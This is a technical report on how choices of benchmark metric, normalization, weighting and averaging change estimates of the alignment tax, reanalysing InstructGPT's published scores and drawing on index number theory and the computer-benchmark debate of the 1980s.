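# How benchmark aggregation choices change conclusions about alignment costs

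## What an alignment tax is and how it becomes one number

An alignment tax is the capability that a language model loses when its developer trains it to be helpful, honest and safe. Researchers usually measure it by running the model on several benchmarks (standard tests with a fixed scoring rule) before and after that training and comparing the average scores. There are many ways to average the scores, and the choice can change how large the tax appears to be, or even whether there appears to be one.

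### Base models, aligned models and why a loss matters

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. At this stage the model has learned a lot but is awkward to use, because continuing a text is a different task from following instructions. When researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments instead of a story.

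Alignment training is further training meant to close this gap. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls a system aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, and most later work uses some version of that definition. The best-known method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these preferences. Finally, OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too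 far from the fine-tuned version. The steps from ranking onward are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many newer experiments instead use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

The base model is the model before the alignment training under study, and the aligned model is the same model afterwards. A base model may already have had some alignment training. For example, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has already been through one round, so it measures the cost of a further round aimed at safety. Some authors call that narrower cost a safety tax.

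Safety training can lower a model's scores on unrelated tasks such as mathematics. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the loss to interference, meaning that the training changes parameters that also support older skills. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and ran a public leaderboard for them, noticed that chat versions of base models sometimes score considerably lower on competition mathematics, and suspected that they had simply become too verbose. A verbose model may not have lost any mathematical ability, but its score still falls.

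People worry about such losses mostly because of the incentives they create. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it encourages people to use models that are more capable but unaligned. Jan Leike, who helped lead that project, argues in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that customers who care about a capability will move to a competitor whose less aligned model is better at it, and that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a tight market. Leike cites DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with stricter safety measures than its rivals and saw less adoption, but concedes that this is only a correlation.

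According to Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax*, the phrase goes back to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It often covers developers' time and extra computing power as well as lost performance. The extra computing power was small for InstructGPT, whose largest model used about 65 petaflop/s-days in its final training runs, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3. The rest of this report considers only lost performance, which is the part that needs benchmarks.

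### The definition and its gap

Leike defines a performance tax one capability at a time. If the base model has performance $Z$ on capability $X$ and the aligned model has a lower performance $Z'$, there is a tax on $X$. This definition needs no average, but it also gives no overall figure, and people who compare training methods generally want one. So the usual definition is

$$\text{tax} = \text{composite(base)} - \text{composite(aligned)},$$

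where a composite score is one number made from several benchmark scores. Sun and colleagues write it in just this form, with a symbol $\Phi$ for "an evaluation metric on a general evaluation suite". The equation leaves open what $\Phi$ is. Any rule that turns a list of scores into a number will do, and each rule gives its own tax.

Papers also differ on the sign. In the equation above, a loss is positive, while other authors subtract in the opposite order. From here on, "score change" means the aligned score minus the base score, on one benchmark or on a composite, so a negative change is a tax and a positive one is a gain.

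### The steps behind a composite score

To compute a composite score for a trained model, a researcher has to choose the benchmarks, choose a metric for each, normalize the scores, weight them and combine them. Only then does the researcher compare the base and aligned models.

Papers differ in which benchmarks they use to measure general ability. Sun and colleagues use six. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, use five, covering knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, code and mathematics. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark study of models that turn harmful after fine-tuning, uses three. The only test on all three lists is IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as including a given keyword. Sun and colleagues also count HHH as a test of general ability,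 although Askell and colleagues wrote it to measure alignment. A model can therefore offset a loss of knowledge in Sun and colleagues' composite score by becoming better aligned.

Each benchmark then needs a metric. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. F1, common in reading comprehension, gives partial credit for overlapping words. If $p$ is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference answer and $r$ is the share of the reference's words that the model produced, then $F1 = 2pr/(p+r)$. A four-word answer that contains the whole of a two-word reference scores 0.67, but would score zero under strict matching. BLEU, used for translation, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a reference, and even good translations score well below 100. Averaging these scores counts a point of BLEU the same as a point of accuracy, even though they measure different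 things.

The metric alone can create an apparent tax. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a small model with a variant of DPO and tested it on tasks about company filings, including extracting a few fields from a passage. Partway through training, accuracy on the extraction task was 61.6% under strict matching, averaged over eight runs. It was 98.8% under a scorer that accepted "1" in place of "Item 1", so almost all of the apparent drop came from a change in answer format.

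Normalization rescales the scores before anyone combines them. Chance correction sets random guessing to 0 and a perfect result to 100:

$$s' = 100 \times \frac{s - c}{100 - c},$$

where $s$ is the raw score and $c$ the score expected from guessing. On a test with four options per question, $c$ is 25. A base score of 70 becomes 60, an aligned score of 64 becomes 52, and a loss of 6 points has turned into a loss of 8. On a test with two options the same loss would double, and on one where the model writes its own answer it would stay at 6. This is why Hugging Face, in *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, remarks that the correction amounts to changing the weight of each benchmark.

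The same post has an example in which the correction reverses a ranking. Model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a two-option test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw averages, 26 to 25. After correction, Hugging Face puts B at about 5 and A near 0. The ranking reverses only if a score below chance counts as roughly zero, a rule that Hugging Face applies there without stating it. Without that rule, the formula turns B's 40 into −20, and A stays ahead with an average of 2 to B's −5.

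Even estimating the score expected from guessing takes some judgement. The leaderboard assumed ten options per question for MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, until a user pointed out that only 83% of the questions have ten. As ekurtic noted in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, the rest have between three and nine, so the true guessing level is between 10.2% and 14%.

Min-max normalization takes its end points from the models in the comparison instead:

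$$s' = 100 \times \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}.$$

Suppose the base model scores 70, the aligned model 64 and a third model 60. These scores rescale to 100, 40 and 0, so the score change is −60. Now add a weak fourth model that scores 40. The base model stays at 100, the aligned model rises to 80, and the score change shrinks to −20, though neither model has changed. If the set contains only the base and aligned models, one gets 100 and the other 0 on every benchmark (barring ties), so a loss of a tenth of a point counts as much as a loss of thirty points.

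A third option is to divide by the base score and report relative change, $100 \times (s_{\text{aligned}} - s_{\text{base}})/s_{\text{base}}$. A rise from 2 to 3 then counts as +50% and a fall from 80 to 79 as −1.25%, so benchmarks with low base scores can outweigh the others.

A benchmark's weight is its share of the composite score, and the weights add up to 1. Leaving a benchmark out gives it a weight of zero. Most papers on the alignment tax weight all their benchmarks equally, often without giving a reason. If a model loses 6 points on one test and gains 2 on another, equal weights give a score change of −2. Weights of one quarter and three quarters give 0, and any smaller weight on the first test gives a gain. An equally weighted average can also be a poor guide to the individual results. By the end of training, scores on Yuan's three tasks had changed by −0.55, −3.52 and −30 points,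 an average of −11.4.

To combine the scores, most researchers take the arithmetic mean, and a few take the geometric mean. With scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ these are

$$A = \sum_i w_i s_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad G = \prod_i s_i^{\,w_i}.$$

Suppose a base model scores 80 and 20 on two equally weighted benchmarks, and an aligned model scores 70 and 28. The arithmetic mean falls from 50 to 49, but the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, rises from 40 to 44.3. The geometric mean rises because it depends on proportional changes, and the increase from 20 to 28 is proportionally larger than the decrease from 80 to 70. Index number theory has axioms that distinguish the two means. The geometric mean also fits badly with chance correction, which can produce zero or negative scores. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and the mean makes little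 sense for negative scores.

People attach thresholds to the difference in scores. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* takes the unweighted mean of three score changes and flags a model as potentially confounded if capability drops by more than 5 points on average while misalignment rises. A model that lost 14 points on school mathematics and nothing on the other two tests would not be flagged, because its average loss would be 4.7 points. The study also lists the three scores separately, so a careful reader would notice the drop in mathematics.

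### What a different composite can change

Changing the composite score can change conclusions about whether a tax exists, how large it is, and which alignment method has the smallest. All three change in the results Sun and colleagues published for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their method, OGPSA, removes from each safety update the part that would, to a first approximation, harm performance on a small sample of general data. One competing method mixes 10,000 general examples into the safety training. The table shows two equally weighted averages of the six general scores.

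| Model | Mean score | Score change (points) | Mean relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.3 | – | – |
| SFT, then DPO | 43.1 | −6.3 | −22.4% |
| SFT, then DPO, with OGPSA | 47.9 | −1.4 | +11.9% |
| DPO with general data | 50.0 | +0.7 | +7.9% |
| DPO with OGPSA | 49.2 | −0.1 | +10.4% |

The model trained with SFT, DPO and OGPSA shows a tax in one column but not in the other. Its mean score falls by 1.4 points, but its mean relative change is a gain of nearly 12%. The gain comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the score rose from 1.90 to 3.28, an increase of only 1.38 points but 73% in relative terms. Without SimpleQA, the mean relative change would be −0.2%.

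Both columns show a tax for plain SFT followed by DPO, but the size differs between them. The mean score is 12.7% lower than the base model's, while the six relative changes average a 22.4% loss. SimpleQA again accounts for much of the gap, this time because its score fell from 1.90 to 0.28.

The best method also depends on the aggregate. With DPO, mixing in general data beats OGPSA on the mean score but loses to it on relative change. Sun and colleagues' headline figure, "Avg. Gain", is a mean relative change over ten benchmarks, four of which are safety tests. OGPSA comes first on it in every setting they tried. They tell readers to treat the individual scores as the primary evidence and the aggregate only as a summary.

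Rankings of methods are probably the most fragile of these conclusions, because the gaps between methods are often much smaller than the tax itself. Kim and colleagues propose a way of selecting training data that loses less capability than competing methods. When they trained the same Llama model for harmlessness, their selection lowered the composite by 0.93 points, and a random selection of the same size lowered it by 1.08. Their selection also improved alignment a good deal more. But the composite is a mean of five benchmarks, so a change of 0.75 points on one of them could erase the 0.15-point difference.

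## One published result computed in several ways

Ouyang and colleagues published the score of every model on every task in the InstructGPT experiment, which makes it convenient for comparing these choices. Eight of the tasks test general ability, and the finished model's tax on them is 7.5%, about one point, or zero, depending on how one combines the scores. A version that OpenAI trained without its remedy for the tax shows a clear loss by every method.

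### What OpenAI did and claimed

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. It used the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm for the reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the largest model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

However, the PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. Ouyang and colleagues name SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension; HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text; and French-to-English translation. OpenAI's announcement of the models, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), attributes the loss to training only on customers' tasks, which can make a model worse at other things.

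The remedy was to keep training the model on ordinary text during the reinforcement learning. At each step, the training program computed one update from the reward and another from a sample of GPT-3's original training data, and added the two. OpenAI called the resulting models PPO-ptx, and these are the ones it usually means by InstructGPT. Their training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right],$$

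where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the model's answer, $r$ the reward model's score and $z$ a passage of the original training data. $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the same for the fine-tuned model from which the reinforcement learning started. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting away from that starting point, and $\gamma$ sets the influence of the ordinary text. Plain PPO has $\gamma = 0$. For PPO-ptx, OpenAI used $\gamma = 27.8$.

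Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy on the 1.3B model, raising $\beta$ to as much as a hundred times its usual value, but this never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP and sharply cut the reward. A $\gamma$ of 20 or more did restore the scores. However, they had used SQuAD and DROP to tune $\gamma$, so recovery on those tests is weaker evidence than recovery on a test not used for tuning.

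The claims about the finished models vary in strength. According to the paper's abstract, InstructGPT has "minimal performance regressions" on public datasets. OpenAI made the stronger claim that "we don't have to compromise on GPT-3's capabilities", as measured by academic tests. Ouyang and colleagues are more cautious in the body of the paper, where they report that PPO-ptx beats GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lags on DROP, SQuAD and translation. None of these claims rests on an average, because Ouyang and colleagues never computed one, so readers who want to know whether GPT-3's capabilities were preserved overall have to calculate one themselves.

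### Eight tasks and seven summaries

The paper's appendix lists scores for twelve models: GPT-3, a version with supervised fine-tuning only, plain PPO and PPO-ptx, each in three sizes. The calculations below use the eight tasks that measure general ability. They leave out two summarization tests because the two rows of scores are identical to each other across all twelve models, presumably through a copying error. The composite scores and error estimates for InstructGPT below are this report's own calculations from the published scores.

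The scores in this table are zero-shot, meaning that the prompt has no solved examples in it. They are for the 175B models.

| Task | What the model has to do | Items | Metric | GPT-3 | PPO-ptx | Score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Choose among four continuations | 10,042 | Accuracy | 78.1 | 80.7 | +2.6 |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 104 | Accuracy | 74.0 | 73.1 | −0.9 |
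| RTE | Decide if a passage supports a conclusion | 277 | Accuracy | 56.3 | 66.8 | +10.5 |
| SST | Label a snippet as positive or negative | 872 | Accuracy | 89.8 | 90.0 | +0.2 |
| QuAC | Answer a series of questions on a text | 7,306 | F1 | 42.55 | 41.60 | −0.95 |
| SQuADv2 | Answer from a text, or reply that it has no answer | 11,873 | F1 | 64.30 | 59.85 | −4.45 |
| DROP | Answer by comparing or counting details in a text | 9,536 | F1 | 27.53 | 15.23 | −12.30 |
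| French–English | Translate a sentence | 1,500 | BLEU | 38.92 | 34.28 | −4.64 |

The next table summarizes the score changes in seven ways, always with equal weights. Few-shot means that the prompt also contains some solved examples.

| Summary | PPO-ptx, zero-shot | PPO-ptx, few-shot | Plain PPO, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | −1.2 | +1.6 | −6.4 |
| Mean after chance correction | +0.1 | +3.4 | −5.2 |
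| Geometric mean | −7.5% | +1.7% | −19.1% |
| Mean relative change | −5.6% | +2.1% | −15.8% |
| Mean after min-max normalization | −8.6 | +6.1 | −33.1 |
| Median score change | −0.9 | −0.2 | −6.9 |
| Gains and losses | 3 and 5 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 6 |

In the zero-shot results for PPO-ptx, the raw mean falls from 58.9 to 57.7. RTE and DROP almost cancel out, since RTE adds 1.3 points to the mean and DROP subtracts 1.5. Most of the remaining loss comes from SQuAD and translation.

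With chance correction, the mean rises from 48.0 to 48.1. Guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on WSC, RTE and SST, and the calculation assumes it scores zero on the other four tasks. The correction doubles the gain on RTE to 21 points and leaves the loss on DROP at 12.3. The larger RTE gain adds another 1.3 points to the composite, enough to cancel the tax.

The geometric mean falls from 55.2 to 51.0, nearly all because of DROP, where the score falls by 45%. Without DROP, the geometric mean would fall by only 0.4%.

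Min-max normalization also magnifies the loss on DROP, but for a different reason. GPT-3 has the best zero-shot DROP score of the twelve models, and the worst score is only 16.9 points lower. A loss of 12.3 points becomes 73 on the new scale, while the gain on RTE becomes 46. The result depends heavily on which models are compared. The tax is 8.6 points with all twelve models, 4.2 with only the four 175B models, and 25 with only GPT-3 and PPO-ptx.

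The median and the count of gains and losses limit the influence of extreme results like those on DROP and RTE, but tiny changes can affect them as much as large ones. The loss on WSC is one question out of 104, and the gain on SST is two out of 872.

The results vary even more by method for the 6B model. Its raw mean rises by 0.4 points and its chance-corrected mean by 3.9, while its geometric mean falls by 7.4%. The big gain is on SST, where GPT-3 at that size scored 61.6% and PPO-ptx scored 90.1%. DROP again shows the big loss, with the score falling by nearly half.

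### Solved examples in the prompt

With solved examples in the prompt, the raw mean of the 175B model rises from 63.1 for GPT-3 to 64.8 for PPO-ptx, so the tax becomes a gain. This is mainly because the loss on DROP shrinks from 12.3 points to 1.9. The loss on SQuAD disappears, with GPT-3 scoring 69.75 and PPO-ptx 69.93.

This suggests that much of the zero-shot loss on DROP comes from how the model answers rather than how well it reads. Correct answers on DROP are typically a few words long, such as "25 to 44", and any extra words lower the F1 score. A model that has learned to reply in helpful full sentences would lose points for correct answers until it saw examples of the expected format. The model trained only with supervised fine-tuning fits this explanation. It scores 15.79 on DROP without examples, about as badly as PPO-ptx, but 35.85 with them, slightly better than GPT-3. Imitating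 the contractors' answers was apparently enough to cause nearly all of the zero-shot loss, which disappeared once the model had seen the format. As with Yuan's extraction task, an apparent loss of capability may be mostly a change of style, but confirming this would require reading the answers.

However, the claim that InstructGPT had no few-shot tax on average depends on RTE, the second-smallest test. RTE rises by 15.1 points, and without it the raw mean falls by 0.3 points instead of rising by 1.6. The other means also fall slightly without RTE, by 0.4 points with chance correction, 1.2% for the geometric mean and 2.8 points with min-max normalization.

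### How much of this is noise

RTE has 277 questions and WSC has 104. A different set of questions of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores, and one can estimate how different. For a test with right and wrong answers, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

As Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, this formula treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool. On RTE, it gives a standard error of 3.0 points for GPT-3 and 2.8 for PPO-ptx. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.1 points, so the 10.5-point gain has a 95% interval from about 2 to 19. On WSC, the standard error of the difference is 6.1 points, and the interval runs from −13 to +11.

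These intervals are probably too wide, because they treat the two models' results as independent although both models answered the same questions. If the models tend to find the same questions hard, the difference between them is less noisy. Miller gives the paired version:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. The published table has only totals, so $\rho$ is unknown. If it were 0.5, the margin on RTE would shrink from ±8 points to ±6.

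The usual confidence intervals are also less reliable on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated results on tests with 100 questions and found that 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. When only the two accuracies are available, they recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For these scores, the probability that PPO-ptx is really better than GPT-3 is then about 99% on RTE and 44% on WSC.

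The gain on RTE is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and the composite depends on that size. GPT-3's score on this test may also be a little low by chance. The 175B version scored 56.3% and the much smaller 6B version 61.7%, although the larger model did better on all seven other tasks.

Without any allowance for pairing, the combined errors on RTE and WSC give the change in the raw mean a margin of about ±1.8 points. Chance correction doubles the errors on both tests along with the scores, so the margin for the change in the corrected mean is ±3.6. Neither the tax of 1.2 points nor the gain of 0.1 is distinguishable from zero. The two methods start from the same scores, so noise doesn't explain why they disagree, but it does leave the sign of both changes uncertain.

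Sampling error is unlikely to explain the zero-shot loss on DROP. The benchmark's questions come in groups about the same passage, which makes them less informative than the same number of unrelated questions. Miller found that accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error on DROP for Anthropic's models, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Even if both models here had a standard error of 1.34 points, the zero-shot loss would be more than six times the standard error of the difference.

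### The loss that survives

Plain PPO's alignment tax is robust to the choice of mean. Its raw mean is 6.4 points below GPT-3's, its chance-corrected mean is 5.2 points below, and its geometric mean is 19% below. It loses 20.6 points on SQuAD, 14.8 on translation and 14.5 on DROP, and its gain of 14.1 on RTE is much smaller than those losses combined. Leaving out any one of the eight tasks still gives a loss by every mean in the table. The loss also persists when prompts include solved examples (few-shot), with a raw mean 7.0 points below GPT-3's.

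PPO-ptx also scores higher than plain PPO in every row of the table, so the finding that mixing in ordinary text reduces the tax holds throughout. The size of the reduction is less clear. PPO-ptx removes about 80% of the tax by the zero-shot raw means, about 60% by the geometric means, and all of it with chance correction.

### Whether some of the methods are unsuitable

One could object that the disagreement over PPO-ptx is artificial, because a competent analyst would reject some of these methods for these data. This seems right for min-max normalization, where the tax is hard to interpret because it can be 4, 9 or 25 points depending on which other models are in the table.

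There is also some experimental evidence against min-max normalization. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared ways of scoring 26 small language models at successive stages of training. They looked for scores that rose steadily during training, were well above chance and ranked the models consistently. Where the metric was accuracy, raw scores and chance-corrected scores clearly did better than min-max normalization. But neither of the two did consistently better than the other, and they are the methods that give different answers about whether the finished InstructGPT has an alignment tax. The 26 models had also had no alignment training, so the evidence is indirect.

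The case for chance correction is strongest on tests like RTE. Suppose a model reliably answers a share $k$ of the questions correctly and guesses at random between the two answers on the rest. Its accuracy is then $k + (1-k)/2$, so a rise of 10.5 points in accuracy means a rise of 21 points in $k$. Under this assumption, $k$ is 12.6% for GPT-3 and 33.6% for PPO-ptx. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the collection of tests from which OpenAI took RTE and WSC, describes an accuracy of about 56% on RTE as near chance, which supports treating GPT-3's score as very low. The floor is slightly ambiguous. *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists the split between the two answers in the 277 questions as 52.7% to 47.3%, so a model that always gave the more common answer would score 52.7%. Using that as the floor raises the composite gain from 0.1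 to 0.2 points.

The correction makes much less sense when the model writes its own answer. On WSC, OpenAI let the model name a noun freely, then converted the reply to "true" or "false" by checking whether it matched the noun in the question. A model that wrote nonsense would nearly always get "false", so its score would be close to the share of questions where "false" was correct, which need not be 50%.

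SQuAD is a bigger problem because its floor is not really zero. *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) explains that SQuAD's second version combined the first version's roughly 100,000 questions with 50,000 that the text does not answer. OpenAI prompted the model to reply "Not in background" to such questions, so a model that always gave this reply would get all of them right and score far above zero. If SQuAD's floor is higher than about 14, the chance-corrected gain of 0.1 turns back into a loss. The one method that shows no zero-shot tax therefore depends on a doubtful assumption about SQuAD's floor.

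The raw mean is still flawed, because it adds BLEU points to accuracy points. Wang and colleagues excluded some text-generation tasks from *SuperGLUE* partly because of doubts about BLEU and similar metrics, and they weighted the remaining tasks equally only because they lacked "a fair criterion" for weighting them differently. The geometric mean avoids the problem of units, since it compares each score only with the base model's score on the same task. But it is very sensitive to low base scores, so in the zero-shot results it mostly reflects the change on DROP. It also depends on which score is treated as zero. After chance correction, GPT-3's score on RTE is only 12.6, so the rise to 33.6 is a very large proportional gain, and the geometric mean goes from a fall of 7.5% to a rise of 2.3%.

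The two kinds of task can also be analyzed separately. Qian and colleagues did this for multiple-choice and generation tasks because the metrics differ. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), a later study that measured the tax in much the same way as OpenAI, sorted its tests into common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation, each with its own metric. For InstructGPT, the four accuracy tasks show an average zero-shot gain of 3.1 points, and the four tasks scored with F1 or BLEU show an average loss of 5.6. Chance correction raises the gain to 5.8 but doesn't change the loss, because the floors for F1 and BLEU are zero. The near-zero composite therefore combines a gain and a loss that appear under both methods. The loss is better established than the gain, at least without solved examples in the prompt, because leaving out RTE reduces the gain to 0.6 points.

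## What index number theory says about averaging scores

Index number theory is the study of formulas for combining many changes into one figure, as a consumer price index (CPI) does with thousands of price changes to measure inflation. Economists list properties that a sensible formula should have, then work out which formulas have them. Most of the theory also applies to alignment taxes if the base model's scores replace last year's prices and the aligned model's scores replace this year's. The theory favors the geometric mean, but the argument assumes that scores behave like prices, which is not quite true of accuracies.

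### Four formulas from price statistics

At the lowest level of a CPI, statisticians may know the prices of several brands of coffee but not how much of each people bought, so they have to combine the price changes without weights. Researchers who weight all their benchmarks equally are in much the same position. Diewert (2021), in *Elementary Indexes*, compares the formulas that statisticians use at this level. With $n$ benchmarks, base scores $x_i$ and aligned scores $y_i$, four of them are

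$$P_D = \frac{\sum y_i}{\sum x_i}, \qquad P_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{y_i}{x_i}, \qquad P_J = \prod \left(\frac{y_i}{x_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad P_H = \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum \frac{x_i}{y_i}\right]^{-1}.$$

An index of 1 means no change, and 0.95 means a 5% tax. Dutot's index $P_D$ (1738) is the ratio of the two mean scores. Carli's index $P_C$ (1764) is the mean of the ratios, or one plus the mean relative change. Jevons's index $P_J$ (1865) is the geometric mean of the ratios, which equals the ratio of the geometric means. $P_H$ is the harmonic mean of the ratios.

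The first two weight the benchmarks very differently. The ratio of mean scores is a weighted mean of the individual ratios, with weights proportional to the base scores. This is why SimpleQA has a weight of 16.7% in Sun and colleagues' mean relative change but only 0.6% in the change in their mean score.

### The tests and which formulas pass

In the table, $P(x,y)$ is the index comparing aligned scores $y$ with base scores $x$, and $z$ is a third model's scores.

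| Test | Requirement | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios | Harmonic mean of ratios | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | $P(x,x) = 1$ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Monotonicity | Raising any aligned score raises $P$ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportionality | $P(x,\lambda y) = \lambda P(x,y)$ | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Invariance to units | Multiplying both models' scores on one benchmark by a constant leaves $P$ unchanged | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
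| Reversal | $P(x,y)\,P(y,x) = 1$ | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Circularity | $P(x,y)\,P(y,z) = P(x,z)$ | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Several of these tests date from the nineteenth century, and the American economist Irving Fisher systematized them in 1922. Diewert (2021), in *The Axiomatic or Test Approach to Index Number Theory*, traces the reversal test to the Dutch economist Pierson, who was so upset in 1896 that common formulas failed it that he proposed abandoning index numbers altogether. Eichhorn and Voeller added the monotonicity test in *Theory of the Price Index* (1976).

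The usual score change, a difference between two arithmetic means, passes the time reversal and circularity tests if they are restated for differences. It changes sign when the models swap places, and the changes from successive stages of training add up to the total. It fails the units test, which formalizes the complaint about adding BLEU points to accuracy points. The median score change fails monotonicity because a benchmark far from the middle can improve without changing the median.

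### Which model is the denominator

Suppose a base model scores 40 and 80 on two benchmarks and the aligned model scores 80 and 40. Dividing the aligned model's scores by the base model's gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25, a gain of 25%. Dividing the other way gives 0.5 and 2, also with a mean of 1.25, so by this measure each model is 25% better than the other. The geometric mean of the ratios is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5} = 1$ in both directions. The ratio of means also shows no change, since both models average 60.

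This isn't a quirk of the example. The arithmetic mean of a set of positive numbers is never below their harmonic mean, and it follows that

$$P_C(x,y)\,P_C(y,x) \ge 1,$$

with equality only when every score changes in the same proportion. A mean relative change therefore leans toward gains and makes taxes look smaller. In the zero-shot InstructGPT results, it gives a loss of 5.6% with GPT-3 as the denominator. With PPO-ptx as the denominator, GPT-3 comes out 10.8% ahead, which amounts to a loss of 9.7%. The geometric mean's 7.5% lies between them.

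The average leans toward gains even if the base model is the natural denominator, as one could argue because training runs from base to aligned. Fisher's view of price indexes also counts against that argument. Time runs in one direction too, but he held that any reason for calculating price changes forward applied equally to calculating them backward.

Because the mean of ratios fails circularity, multiplying its results across training stages can misstate the overall change. Suppose supervised fine-tuning moves a model's scores on two benchmarks from (40, 80) to (80, 40), and DPO moves them back. The mean of ratios shows a 25% gain at each stage, which compounds to a 56% gain even though the final scores are the same as the initial ones.

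Statistical agencies have changed official inflation figures because of the reversal failure. Eurostat does not allow the mean of ratios in the index it uses to compare inflation across the European Union. In *Is the Carli index flawed?*, Levell (2014) examines the decision by Britain's Office for National Statistics to replace the mean of ratios with the geometric mean in a new version of the retail price index.

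### Why only the geometric mean is left

Diewert gives a theorem that any continuous, positive index with the six properties in the table must be a geometric mean of the ratios with fixed weights. The reasoning is short for an index that depends only on the scores.

Circularity means that the index is a ratio of two composite scores. To see this, fix some reference model $r$ and define $h(y) = P(r,y)$. Then $P(r,x)\,P(x,y) = P(r,y)$, so $P(x,y) = h(y)/h(x)$. Rescale $h$ so that a model scoring 1 on everything has a composite of 1. Invariance to units then requires $h(\lambda y) = h(\lambda)\,h(y)$, where $\lambda y$ means multiplying each score by its own constant. The only continuous functions that do this are products of powers:

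$$h(y) = \prod y_i^{\,w_i}.$$

Monotonicity makes every $w_i$ positive, and proportionality makes them add up to 1. If the formula must also treat all benchmarks alike, the weights are equal.

That result is strong, but price statisticians don't treat it as final. When they have data on quantities as well as prices, they use longer lists of tests, and the tests can conflict with one another. *Fisher's Tests Revisited* (Eichhorn, 1976) showed that even a considerably weakened version of Fisher's system of tests is inconsistent, although dropping any one test makes it consistent. Fisher was willing to give up circularity because it forces the weights to stay constant while people's spending changes. That objection matters less for benchmarks, where researchers normally keep the weights constant anyway.

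The bigger difference is that spending gives a price index natural weights, while benchmark composites have no similar source. Diewert considers all unweighted formulas unsatisfactory, including the geometric mean, and would prefer that statisticians collect the missing quantity data. For language models, the equivalent would be data on how often people ask for each kind of task.

### The argument over computer speed

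Computer engineers had a similar dispute in the 1980s. Fleming and Wallace, in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986), recommended the geometric mean for benchmark results normalized to a reference machine, because the ranking then doesn't depend on the choice of machine. Smith, in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988), replied that the geometric mean was consistent, but "consistently wrong". Smith argued that the faster computer is the one that finishes a given set of programs first, so any summary has to follow total running time.

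Smith made the point by adding the geometric means to one of Fleming and Wallace's own tables. The figures are running times, so lower is better, and the weights are each program's share of the work.

| Processor | Time on program 1 (weight 0.6) | Time on program 2 (weight 0.4) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

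Processor Y is the fastest by the geometric mean but the slowest by the arithmetic mean. Someone who has to run this mix of programs will wait longest with Y.

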